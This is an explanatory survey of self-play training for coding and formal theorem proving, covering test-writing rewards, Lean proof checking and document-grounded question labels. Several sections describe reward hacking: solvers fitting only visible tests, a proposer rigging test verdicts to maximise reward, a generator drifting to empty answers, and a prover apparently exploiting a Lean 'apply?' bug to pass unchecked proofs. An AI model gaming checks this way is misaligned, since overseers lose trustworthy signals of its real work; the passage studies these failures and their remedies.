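Wei and colleagues started from a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro, which are more complex. They put the standard error of such comparisons on SWE-bench Verified at about two points, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain the gain. Self-play also outperformed training on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. Both benchmarks describe their issues in ordinary English, which the self-play tasks never did, so some of what the solver learned carried over to a kind of description it had not seen in self-play.

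The solver sees the tests that will grade it, so it could write code that satisfies those tests and nothing else. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests hidden in future. They also argue that a far more capable proposer that controlled the tests could make their verdicts depend on chance instead of the quality of the repair, and so set the solve rate at whatever level earns it the most reward. The solver would then have nothing to learn. Requiring the same verdict every time a repair is tested does not remove the problem, because verdicts could still vary arbitrarily from one repair to another. Based on this theoretical argument, the researchers recommend that proposers stay close to real code and to their original instructions.

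Sound tests do not guarantee useful bugs either. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, gave the proposer correct programs and existing tests, so it only had to break the programs. As training went on, the proposer drifted towards bugs that were difficult but unrealistic. The tests could detect a bug but could not determine whether a programmer would make that mistake. The solver got better at repairing human-written bugs at first, then got worse.

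Choi and colleagues then rewarded the proposer for producing bugs that resembled a set of 900 reference bugs, and added the reference bugs to the solver's training. The average repair rate was 7.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary self-play. The reference bugs came from the same four kinds of source as the bugs in the evaluation, so the benefit might be smaller for bugs from other kinds of source.

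### Training coders and test writers together

Other systems train a model to write the tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, a method in which one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. The system runs every program against every generated test and against trusted tests that come with the problem. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and the program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

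Rewarding the tests is harder. A simple rule would pay 1 for any test that every correct program passes, but Wang and colleagues warn that this encourages tests that almost anything can pass. CURE pays according to two rules:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass it.

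Applied to the three programs in the earlier example, the rules give these rewards.

| Test | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 → 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 → 3 | 1 | 1 |
| −4, −9 → −4 | 1 | 2 |
| −4, −9 → −9 | 0 | −1 |

The simple rule pays the weakest test as much as the strongest one, while CURE's rules rank all four sensibly.

Wang and colleagues derived their reward from a calculation about choosing between programs by counting the tests that each one passes. Let a be the share of generated tests that are correct. Let w be the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and v the chance that it passes an incorrect one. The analysis assumes that correct programs pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one. On average, a correct program then outscores a wrong program by this much per test:

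μ = a(1 − w) − (1 − a)v

Adding tests makes the correct program almost certain to win if μ is positive, but makes the wrong program win more often if μ is negative. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, w was 42.2% and v was 14.7% with the simple reward, and CURE's reward lowered them to 36.5% and 9.1%. If half the tests were correct in both cases, μ would rise from about 0.22 to 0.27.

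The danger is greatest when the model makes the same mistake in its tests and its programs, because v is then high. Suppose 40% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 80% of the incorrect ones. Then μ is −0.24, so writing more tests does harm.

CURE trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on about 4,500 competition problems. On average, the share of generated tests that were correct rose by 37.8 percentage points, and the share of correct programs rose by 5.3. Tests are often easier to write than solutions, since a test needs the right output for only one input. Even so, the smaller model's tests were correct only 45.6% of the time on problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

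CURE needs trusted tests but not trusted solutions, and its rewards are only as reliable as those tests. Suppose the only trusted test in the example is 3, 1, 2 → 3. The program that starts its maximum at zero would then count as correct. The test on −4 and −9 would earn nothing because it rejects that program, even though the program is wrong, while a copy of the trusted test would earn 1.

Wang and colleagues also trained a separate coding model using tests written by a trained 4-billion-parameter model instead of trusted tests. The gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. But the model that wrote the tests had learned from trusted tests, so the result does not show that trusted tests are unnecessary.

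UTRL, another system of this kind, trains one model to write tests that catch a second model's bugs, and trains the second model to pass them. According to *RM -RF* (2026), a small model trained this way wrote better tests than OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But UTRL still depends on reference programs during training, according to the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026). Running a reference program on any input gives the expected output, which exposes tests like the last one in the table.

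Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, also keep a trusted measure of correctness. They call it "permissiveness collapse" when rewards for high pass rates lead a model to write trivial tests. To prevent this, they reward a test for how much its results reveal about which programs are correct. But a wrong test can score as well as a right one on this measure. In the example, 3, 1, 2 → 3 and the wrong test −4, −9 → −9 give opposite results for all three programs, so they carry the same amount of information. The researchers therefore reward only tests that correct programs tend to pass and wrong ones tend to fail. Their method raised one-attempt accuracy by 5.8 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter model.

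*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no trusted tests or solutions, but it also does not train the model. It improves a pool of programs and a pool of tests while the model works on a single problem. The model first lists possible solutions and the ways each might fail, then writes test inputs aimed at those failures. It works out the expected output for each input several times and keeps the test only if most of its answers agree.

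The system then runs every program against every test and repeats four steps:

1. Replace programs that fail every test.
2. Rewrite the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that none pass, since a wrong test may happen to match a particular wrong program.
3. Repair programs using the test that most programs pass, leaving aside tests that all pass.
4. Replace tests that all programs pass or that none pass.

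If several programs still tie for the most tests passed, the system runs them on new inputs and chooses from the group whose outputs agree most. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the procedure raised the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3% and the accuracy of the final choice of program from 22.1% to 33.2%. That matched or exceeded the 7-billion-parameter model trained with CURE.

Without an outside standard, however, the system can lose its most useful tests. If every program in the pool initializes its maximum to zero, all of them fail the correct test on −4 and −9, and the fourth step replaces that test. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a test no program passes may reveal a bug that all the programs share, but they think the test is more likely to be faulty. Requiring answers to agree also tends to remove difficult inputs, because their outputs are hard to work out.

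CoSPlay does not change the model's weights, so a mistaken consensus affects only one answer. In training, the same mistake would affect later programs and tests. *ZeroCoder* (2026) addresses this harder problem by training a model on its own programs and tests, with no trusted material. It identifies test quality as the main obstacle, because self-written tests often let wrong programs pass.

### A generator that drifts to empty answers

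A model can also learn to judge programs without writing tests, which creates another way for the two roles to fail together. *V1* (Singh, Li et al., 2026) trains one model to write programs and to score them in pairs. As the writer, it earns 1 if its program passes all the trusted tests and 0 otherwise. As the verifier, it gives each program a score from 0 to 1, and its reward depends on how close the scores are to 1 for correct programs and 0 for incorrect ones.

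Singh and colleagues warn that the program writer may collapse into producing empty or obviously wrong answers, which the verifier can easily recognise. If the verifier scores two empty answers at 0, it earns the full reward of 1 for the pair, although neither role has done anything useful. The combined training objective includes both this reward and the program writer's own.

The program writer gains nothing directly from an empty answer, but on a hard problem its own reward may not discourage it from drifting towards empty answers. If every attempt fails, they all earn 0, so a serious attempt earns no more than an empty one. The paper does not report how often the collapse occurred or how far it went, so its practical importance is uncertain.

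The fix is to train the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program, so that it gets no reward for two empty answers. This requires trusted tests, because the system must identify the correct programs before it can choose the pairs.

As a separate safeguard, Singh and colleagues reward the verifier only for scores within 0.2 of the truth. Otherwise, it could give every program a score of 0.5 and earn half the reward without distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones. With both safeguards, their model wrote more correct programs on the first attempt than one trained only to write programs, by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points on three benchmarks.

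### Flawed tests in a benchmark that people had checked

Most of these designs rely on trusted tests somewhere, but even people find good tests hard to write. Wei and colleagues reported their larger gain on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that people had reviewed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which it had selected because models often failed to solve them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

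That percentage applies to the 138 audited problems, not the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed. The true share could be higher, but probably not close to 59%, because problems that models often fail are more likely than others to have tests that reject correct answers.

Such flaws do more damage in training than in evaluation because the model learns from them. If the wrong test −4, −9 → −9 were the only trusted test for the example problem, CURE would pass the program that returns the last number and fail the correct program. A generated copy of the wrong test would earn 2, and the correct test −4, −9 → −4 would earn −1.

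## What formal proof checkers guarantee and what they do not

Unlike a test, a formal proof covers every case of the statement it proves, and a computer can check it without anyone deciding which cases matter. This makes proof checkers the strictest checks for self-play, but they verify only that a proof establishes the statement as written. The statement may still be useless or mean something other than its author intended.

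### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Isabelle is a similar system. A statement in Lean names its variables, lists its premises and gives a conclusion. For example, *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) uses a statement about a real number x, with the premise that x lies between 0 and 1 and the conclusion that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)².

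People and models usually write a Lean proof as a series of commands called tactics. One tactic might expand the right-hand side to 1 + 2x + x², and another might finish the proof from the fact that 2x is not negative. Lean converts the tactics into a full proof made of elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. Users have to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or the model that wrote the proof.

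This nearly removes mislabelling. Suppose the proposer miscounts, as in the earlier example, and claims there are six whole numbers from 3 to 9. When the checker only compared answers, the proposer earned a high reward if the solver made the same mistake just once. In Lean, the false claim has no proof, so every attempt fails and the proposer earns nothing. One successful attempt in eight is enough to show that a statement is true.

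A proposer that writes directly in Lean also avoids a problem Chauhan and colleagues found with English specifications, where one model misread "at most n" in both roles. A Lean statement has one fixed meaning, and the kernel checks proofs against that meaning even if the model misreads it.

### False statements that look like hard ones

A failed attempt provides much less information than a successful one, because the solve rate is zero both for false statements and for true statements that are too hard for the solver.

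Dong and Ma ran into this problem with LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated automatically from ordinary mathematical language. Their solver had proved 28.5% of them by the end of training. They then examined 20 randomly chosen unproved statements by hand and found that only seven were provable. From this sample, they estimated that the most any solver could prove is between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection.

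Translation errors explain only some of the 13 unprovable statements. Nine were accurate translations of flawed originals, which often left out an assumption. According to one of them, a√(b² + c²) + b√(c² + a²) + c√(a² + b²) is at most 3√2, or about 4.2, for any real numbers a, b and c. But if all three numbers are 2, the total is about 17. The original author probably left out a restriction on the size of the numbers.

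A solver that only looks for proofs could work on this statement forever. If it also tries to prove the negation, that some a, b and c give a larger total, it needs only three such numbers and some arithmetic. Proving the negation shows that the statement is false, so the system can stop attempting it, and gives the solver a verified proof to learn from.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, a system that searches for proofs or disproofs of problems written in Lean and learns from the ones it finds. The company used a version of its Gemini model to translate about one million problems into Lean. According to the announcement, AlphaProof trained by "proving or disproving millions of problems". At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth.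 AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on variations it generated of the contest problems.

The announcement does not compare AlphaProof with a version that searched only for proofs, so it is unclear how much the disproofs helped. Some statements remain unresolved because both searches fail. They may be too hard for the system to prove or disprove, and a few mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms.

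### Minimo and STP

Minimo, a system from 2024, learns to prove theorems starting with only the axioms of a mathematical domain. As *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) explains, Minimo's proposer generates statements by constrained decoding, which blocks any symbol that would break the rules of the formal language. This guarantees that every statement is well formed, but a well-formed statement can still be false, as "2 + 2 = 5" is. The solver then searches for a proof by exploring many possible sequences of steps. The proposer is meant to write statements that are hard but provable, so they must get harder as the solver improves.

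Minimo works in a simplified setting with a limited choice of proof steps, and its training ran for only five rounds. Dong and Ma applied the idea in Lean and Isabelle with their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which starts from a pretrained language model and ran for about 50 rounds.

STP's proposer takes a theorem that the solver has already proved and a lemma, a smaller result used in the proof, and writes a related conjecture. For example, from the theorem about 1 + x² above, it produced the conjecture that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n of at least 1. This conjecture is harder to prove than the theorem, but much the same method works.

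The solver makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. The proposer then trains on its own earlier conjectures, but only on those that pass three filters:

- The solver proved the conjecture in at least one attempt and at most eight, a solve rate above 0 and no higher than 1/4.
- The proof used the lemma that the proposer received.
- The shortest proof was not unusually short for the length of the conjecture. The system drops the lowest fifth by this ratio, to discourage statements that are complicated without being interesting.

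Finally, the system gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in LeanWorkbook. In early runs without this step, the proposer mostly wrote conjectures about algebraic manipulation, even when it started from theorems in number theory.

The difficulty reward is highest when the solver succeeds only once, while STP's first filter does not distinguish one success from eight. A single success is more reliable evidence here than in systems that compare answers, because a lucky guess cannot produce a valid proof. False conjectures fail the first filter automatically, but the solver still wastes 32 attempts on each.

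In the Lean experiment, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, more than double the previous best of 13.2%, but that earlier result came from a different model, so some of the difference may reflect STP's starting point rather than self-play. When Dong and Ma left the proofs of conjectures out of the final round of training, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts fell from 61.2% to 58.3% on miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, and from 19.5% to 17.4% on the college-level ProofNet. Both versions used LeanWorkbook proofs found during self-play, so this comparison probably understates the total benefit of self-play.

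The Isabelle experiment suggests why conjectures help. At one point in training, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved LeanWorkbook statements succeeded, which left the solver almost nothing to learn from. By contrast, it proved at least 47% of the proposer's conjectures. In comparisons from the same points in training, progress was also faster with conjectures than without them.

### Proving that two programs are the same

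Formal proofs can also check claims about programs. Poon and Miceli Barone (2026), in *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, built a game around whether two programs always give the same output. They used Haskell, a language whose functions have no hidden side effects, and Liquid Haskell, a tool that checks proofs about Haskell programs.

One input that produces different outputs is enough to show that two programs differ. If one program labels 0 "zero" and another labels it "non-positive", running both on 0 shows the difference. Showing that two programs are equivalent is harder, because however many outputs match, the programs could still differ on another input. For example, a program that adds a whole number to itself always gives the same result as one that doubles it, but showing this for every whole number requires a proof.

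Each turn of the game has four steps:

1. The system picks a Haskell program and decides at random whether the proposer must write an equivalent program or a different one.
2. The proposer writes the new program and supplies either a proof of equivalence or an input on which the two programs disagree.
3. Liquid Haskell checks the proof, or the computer runs both programs on the input. The system discards the pair if the check fails.
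4. The solver sees the two programs, but not the proof or the input, and judges ten times whether they are equivalent.

The system does not treat a failed proof as evidence that two programs differ, so it discards the pair without labelling it. This removes most of the equivalence attempts. Over seven rounds, only 34 of 1,750 passed, compared with 903 of 1,750 attempts to write a different program. The proposer was a small model with 7 billion parameters and was poor at writing proofs. Liquid Haskell also handles some kinds of program poorly, such as those that may never finish, so the remaining pairs probably lean towards programs that are easy to reason about.

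The proposer's pairs became somewhat harder. Average difficulty rose from 0.50 to 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the solver is always wrong. Even at the end, the solver was right about 88% of the time. The researchers trained the solver only once, after the last round, so the experiment shows a proposer adapting to a fixed solver. It does not test whether the two can keep improving together.

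The solver's accuracy on new pairs built from unfamiliar programs rose only from 88.2% to 88.8% after training. The correct answer was "different" for about 93% of the valid pairs in the final round. If the test had a similar mix, a solver that always answered "different" would have scored higher.

The gains on other tasks were larger. The solver's first-attempt accuracy on Haskell problems rose from 17.7% to 26.4% on HumanEval and from 26.7% to 36.9% on MBPP, two programming benchmarks. Accuracy on EquiBench, a separate test of program equivalence, rose by up to 13.3 percentage points. But the solver still performed at about chance level when finding memory errors in C programs.

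Poon and Miceli Barone say the equivalence proofs help in a way that counterexamples alone cannot. They compared four training mixes on EquiBench pairs written in Python.

| Equivalent pairs | Different pairs | Accuracy, renamed variables | Accuracy, changed algorithm | Accuracy, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 903 | 69.8% | 57.4% | 55.9% |
| 0 | 1,839 | 61.4% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| 62 | 78 | 63.2% | 55.5% | 54.7% |
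| 0 | 156 | 65.8% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

The mix with 34 equivalent pairs did better on all three tests than the mix with 1,839 different pairs and no equivalent ones. But results were less consistent for the two small mixes, which the researchers designed to separate the effect of proofs from the effect of quantity. The small mix with equivalent pairs scored 2.2 points and 1.0 point higher than the other on two tests and 2.6 points lower on the third. The researchers acknowledge that these samples are small.

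The first result also has a simpler explanation. A solver that trains only on pairs whose correct answer is "different" may learn to give that answer too readily. This would explain why training on 1,839 such pairs led to lower accuracy on renamed variables than training on 156 did. A few equivalent pairs might correct the bias just by showing that the other answer is possible, whether or not the proofs teach anything about reasoning.

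The formal check in this game also covers less than it does in STP. It confirms the proposer's claim about the two programs, but the solver only has to answer yes or no. The solver is trained on its reasoning whenever its answer is correct, even if the reasoning is bad. An STP solver has to produce a proof, so the checker tests its argument as well as its conclusion.

### Statements that do not say what their authors meant

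A proof can be valid even if it proves the wrong statement. Of the 20 LeanWorkbook statements that Dong and Ma examined, four did not accurately express the original problem, even though the original was clear. One of the four had "xy" where it needed "x * y". Lean treats "xy" as the name of a separate variable, which can take any value, so the premise no longer restricts x and y as intended.

Errors like this are common enough to affect how researchers prepare their data. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* started with 5,000 automatically translated Lean problems and used GPT 5 mini, an OpenAI model, to flag those that were impossible to prove because of translation errors. Removing the flagged problems cut the set by about a third, to 3,323.

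That filter relied on a language model's opinion rather than on disproofs, so it may have removed some provable problems and kept some impossible ones. It also targeted only impossible problems, but a mistranslation can instead make a problem too easy. Suppose the original problem is to find the smallest whole number whose square is greater than 50 (the answer is 8). If the translation states only that some whole number has a square greater than 50, the solver can prove it with 100. The kernel will accept the proof, and neither a search for a disproof nor a filter for impossible problems will reveal the mistake.

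How much a mistranslation matters depends on what the statement is for. A mistranslated training problem that can be proved still gives the solver a correct proof to learn from, though perhaps not a useful one. The error is more serious when someone wants the answer to a particular question. Google DeepMind used a model to translate its training problems into Lean but had people translate the Olympiad problems.

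A proposer that invents statements directly in Lean has no informal problem to mistranslate, but it can still write valid statements that are too convoluted to help the solver. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* therefore adds a model that scores their quality.

### Premises that contradict each other

A statement can also be true for an empty reason. Suppose a problem says that n is a natural number, that n is less than zero, and that therefore n equals n + 1. Lean will accept a proof, which runs as follows:

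1. Assume the premise that n is less than zero.
2. Recall that no natural number is less than zero.
3. These two facts contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so n equals n + 1.

The last step applies a standard rule of logic. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Here A is never true, which makes the statement what mathematicians call vacuous, and the same proof would work if the conclusion were that there are only ten prime numbers.

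Any solver should spot the contradiction in this example, but a proposer can write one that is harder to see. Suppose the premises are that a, b and c are each greater than 1/2 and add up to 1, and the conclusion is a complicated inequality. A solver may fail if it tries to prove the inequality directly, but it can finish in a few lines by adding the three lower bounds, which contradict the sum of 1. If the solver notices this in only one attempt in eight, the proposer earns a high reward for difficulty. This would train the solver to look for contradictions, which is a useful skill in small amounts, instead of training it to prove inequalities. STP's filter against unusually short proofs would probably remove some of these statements, although Dong and Ma designed it for another purpose.

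To test for inconsistent premises, the system can keep them and replace the conclusion with a plain contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If the solver can prove that, the premises are inconsistent and the system can reject the problem. If it can't, the premises may still be inconsistent, because the solver may have missed the contradiction. To show that the premises are consistent, the system can prompt the proposer for an example that satisfies them all, and Lean can check it. Trying to prove the negation of the original statement does not help. In the first example, the negation is that some natural number is less than zero and does not equal itself plus one, which is false. *ProofGate*, a tool for auditing published Lean proofs, treats vacuity as separate from proof validity.

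### Faults in the software around the kernel

The guarantee also depends on the kernel checking the proof. A training system usually communicates with Lean through other software, which starts the check, reads the result and signals whether to give a reward. If that software reports success before the check finishes, the solver can be rewarded for proofs the kernel never accepted.

This happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem prover that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Lean lets people leave a gap in an unfinished proof by writing "sorry", and normally warns them that the proof is incomplete. Another command, "apply?", searches Lean's library for results that might help. It is meant for interactive use, and a proof that still contains it also has a gap. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a bug in older versions of Lean could suppress the warning when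 a proof used "apply?" in certain circumstances. Lean then reported success although the theorem had not passed the kernel's normal check. At least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs depended on the bug, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

Lean users discussed the faulty proofs in early May 2025 on the community's chat forum, Lean Zulip (2025). One of them, Jason Rute, expected DeepSeek's miniF2F result to change by only one problem but urged the company to recheck every proof. *ProofGate* later examined 635 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover, Kimina-Prover-72B, and found none with a gap of this kind. It is unclear why the known faulty proof did not appear, though DeepSeek may have replaced it by then.

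The fault had little effect on published scores, but it is more worrying when the checker's verdicts are used for training. *LeanTree* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model did better than its 671-billion-parameter model on some problems involving cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. It suggests that the smaller model may have learned to exploit the command while the larger one had not. This would be the kind of error that Egashira and colleagues found most harmful, in which the checker accepts the same wrong answer every time. In self-play, the proposer could also learn to write statements on which the trick works, including false ones.

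A similar fault appeared in *NanoProof* (2026), which used an interface that let the prover apply one tactic at a time but did not have the kernel check everything the tactics produced. The interface accepted 12 incorrect proofs from the prover on the miniF2F validation set. Its developers have since added a full check after each tactic, and *NanoProof* separately verifies every finished proof in Lean itself.

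Independent checking of this kind is the main remedy, but the second checker has to test for the right flaw. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof by DeepSeek's smaller model that compiled on a widely used checking server and passed a scan for the word "sorry". The proof looked like an ordinary argument by induction, but its main step ended in "apply?". The researchers found the gap only when they had Lean list every assumption behind the finished theorem. However, users on Lean Zulip reported that the same server had flagged other DeepSeek proofs as incomplete. The two accounts may involve different versions or settings.

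Listing a proof's assumptions can also reveal that the proof relies on more than the kernel. One tactic, "native_decide", settles a question by compiling and running a program, so anyone who accepts the result has to trust Lean's whole compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that known bugs in this larger body of code have allowed proofs of contradictions, from which any statement follows. It recommends using an up-to-date version of Lean, inspecting each proof's assumptions, and running a separate program called comparator, which allows only a conservative set of assumptions and rejects tactics such as native_decide.

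As a simpler precaution, *LeanTree* bans "apply?" by default. A ban works well against a known fault, but it can't stop a model from finding a new one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* also recommends applying the strictest checks to the training reward, not only to the final results. Checking proofs after training can correct a published score, but by then the model has learned from faulty proofs that earned rewards.

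## Reference answers from documents, and errors that proposer and solver share

For factual questions, such as what year a bridge opened, a self-play system needs reference answers that come from something people have written, because neither a program nor a formal proof can establish the answer. In document-grounded self-play, the proposer reads a document and writes a question along with an answer taken from the text. The solver must answer without that document, either from memory or by searching for evidence. This gives the proposer an advantage even when one model plays both roles, because finding a fact on a page is easier than recalling it or searching for it.

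The document comes from outside the model, but the model interprets the passage and writes the answer used as the label, so the label is only as accurate as the model's reading.

### Labels that a model reads from a page

SPICE, a system from 2025, takes its documents from a large collection. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, summarise its rewards. The solver earns 1 if its answer matches the one extracted from the document. The proposer earns nothing for an invalid question, and for a valid one it earns

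reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

where v is the variance of a set of sampled answers. If each answer counts as 1 when it matches the label and 0 when it does not, the variance is s(1 − s), where s is the solve rate. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the answers match, and the proposer then earns 1. The reward falls to 0.82 when a quarter match and to 0.37 when only one in eight does. A wrong label that the solver matches once in eight attempts would therefore earn much less than the 0.875 it earns under the difficulty reward.

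Dr. Zero and Search Self-Play train models that look for evidence with a search tool. According to *False Frontiers*, both follow the usual self-play loop, except that the proposer draws its questions and labels from documents. Dr. Zero uses the difficulty reward on a different scale. The solver makes five attempts, and if k of them match the label, the proposer earns (5 − k)/4, or nothing when k is 0 or 5.

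A check before admission can reject a garbled question or one whose answer does not appear in the document. Checking that the recorded answer is correct is much harder. Suppose a passage gives 1904 as the year work on a bridge began and 1911 as the year the first trains crossed it. The proposer asks when the bridge opened and records 1904. The question is clear and the year appears in the passage, but the answer is wrong. An executor avoids this kind of mistake because it runs a program without interpreting it. With a document, the only way to catch the error is to read the passage again, and if the same model rereads it, it may make the same mistake.

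A proposer that reads a document carefully can still produce a bad label. The document may be wrong or out of date, or the question may depend on context that the solver lacks. For example, a proposer reading an article from 1998 can answer "How many people work at the factory?", but a solver without the article cannot know which year the question refers to.

Published comparisons disagree about how much documents help. Yu, Liang and colleagues list average scores on nine benchmarks for the model Qwen3-8B-Base. It scores 53.7 with R-Zero, which uses no documents, and 55.4 with SPICE, which uses them. The 55.4 comes from SPICE's own developers. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by another team, gives 53.8 for R-Zero and 53.9 for SPICE on the same model and benchmarks, which reduces SPICE's advantage from 1.7 points to 0.1.

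### How a wrong label comes back as a reward

A wrong label does more damage when the proposer returns to the same document. *False Frontiers* traces the route in Dr. Zero, and the bridge shows how it could work:

1. The proposer asks when the bridge opened and records 1904.
2. The solver finds a similar account and answers 1911 in four attempts. In the fifth, it confuses the two dates and answers 1904.
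3. The system rewards only the fifth attempt, so the update makes 1904 more likely.
4. In the next round, the proposer asks how old the bridge was in 1950. It misreads the passage again and records 46 instead of 39.
5. The solver has partly learned the wrong date and answers 46 in two of five attempts. The proposer earns 0.75.

If the solver had not been trained on the wrong date, it might never have answered 46, and the proposer would have received no reward for this second wrong label. In the researchers' version of the loop, the update does not directly train the proposer on the answer it records, so the reward acts through the questions it learns to write.

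The reward formula partly limits this process. A question gets no reward once the solver gives the wrong answer in all five attempts, so an error is rewarded only while the solver is still learning it.

The researchers call the result "co-cheating", a term they say does not imply intentional coordination. Ordinary reward updates can produce the pattern without either role representing the other or aiming to deceive anyone.

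### Auditing the loop

To find out how often this happens, the researchers ran Dr. Zero with two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Training lasted three rounds, each with 18 updates to the proposer and 25 to the solver. They saved the document, the label and the solver's five answers at every step, then had a separate model judge them after training. The audit had no influence on the training itself. It produced five measures:

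- **Label truth** is the share of labels that are correct.
- **Solver truth** is the share of the solver's answers that are correct.
- **Agreement** is the share of answers that match the label.
- **False agreement** is the share of answers that match the label when both are wrong.
- **Lost credit** is the share of answers that are correct but earn nothing because the label is wrong.

The training loop can observe only agreement. An answer that matches a correct label counts towards both agreement and solver truth, so the difference between those two measures comes entirely from wrong labels:

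agreement − solver truth = false agreement − lost credit

For the 9B model in the last round, agreement was 75.2% and the solver's true accuracy was 68.9%. The 6.3-point difference equals false agreement (8.8%) minus lost credit (2.5%). Comparing agreement with accuracy can hide wrong rewards, because these two errors offset each other. If both were 10%, agreement would equal true accuracy even though 20% of the rewards were wrong.

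In the first round, false agreement was 0.4% for the 4B model and 0.3% for the 9B model. Wrong labels mostly led to lost credit, because the solver disagreed with them. By the third round, false agreement had risen to 6.1% for the 4B model and 8.8% for the 9B model, while lost credit had fallen. About 9% of the 4B model's agreements with labels were then on wrong answers, as were about 12% of the 9B model's. The researchers argue that harder questions cannot explain this, since difficulty should make both the proposer and solver less accurate but should not make them converge on the same wrong answer.

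The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which built its own answer from the source document before judging the label and the solver's answers. It is a different and more capable model than the ones in training, so it is less likely to share their mistakes. But the researchers report no comparison between its verdicts and human judgements. They say human checking at every step is impractical because many questions require following evidence through long, specialised documents. Humans could still have checked a few hundred cases, which would have shown how far to trust the numbers.

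The auditor reached a verdict on about 86% of the cases and left the rest unresolved because the source did not support an answer. A question that its own source cannot answer is also faulty, so the audit may miss some of the worst problems. The auditor's errors could also make false agreement look more common than it is, for example by rejecting a correct answer that both roles had given. This would happen more often if the questions became harder to judge over time.

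### Checking each question six times

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, multi-sample verification, tests each question before it enters the training pool. Without seeing the proposer's answer, the model being trained answers the question three times with the document and three times without it. The system admits the question only if at least two answers in each set agree and the two majority answers match. That shared answer replaces the proposer's label.

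In the bridge example, the proposer's 1904 would be checked against three fresh readings of the passage. If the misreading was a slip, the other readings would probably give 1911. If the model tends to confuse the two dates, most of the six answers could be 1904, and the system would confirm the error. In the experiments, verification reduced false agreement only from 6.1% to 5.7% for the 4B model and from 8.8% to 7.2% for the 9B model. The share of correct labels for the 4B model stayed at 74.7%.

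The test also tends to reject hard questions, because it requires the model to give the right answer without the document. Suppose the model always answers correctly with the document, answers correctly without it with probability p, and never gives the same wrong answer twice. The question then passes with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is 90% when p is 0.8 but only 16% when p is 0.25. Questions that the model usually gets wrong are often the ones it could learn most from, and most of them would never reach the solver.

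### Scoring by a solver that never trained on the source

The second remedy, CrossFit, keeps the labels but changes which solver determines the proposer's reward. The system permanently assigns each document to one of two groups and trains a separate extra solver on each group's questions. From the second round on, each extra solver scores new questions from the other group. The main solver still trains on questions from both groups.

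If the bridge passage is in group A, the solver that scores the question about the bridge's age has never trained on the label 1904. It may still make the same mistake independently, but it can't have learned the mistake from an earlier label from that passage. The idea comes from a statistical method in which researchers fit a model to one part of their data and use it to predict another. That method's mathematical guarantees do not apply to CrossFit, partly because the proposer keeps changing the questions.

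CrossFit reduced false agreement to 3.0% and 3.7%, about half the original level or less. The table gives the averages for the third round.

| Model | Method | Labels correct | Solver correct | Agreement | False agreement | Lost credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Standard loop | 74.7% | 66.9% | 71.0% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| 4B | Six extra samples | 74.7% | 70.8% | 74.5% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| 4B | CrossFit | 81.9% | 68.6% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
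| 4B | Both | 84.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 9B | Standard loop | 73.7% | 68.9% | 75.2% | 8.8% | 2.5% |
| 9B | Six extra samples | 77.0% | 72.7% | 78.8% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| 9B | CrossFit | 85.1% | 71.2% | 70.9% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 9B | Both | 87.8% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

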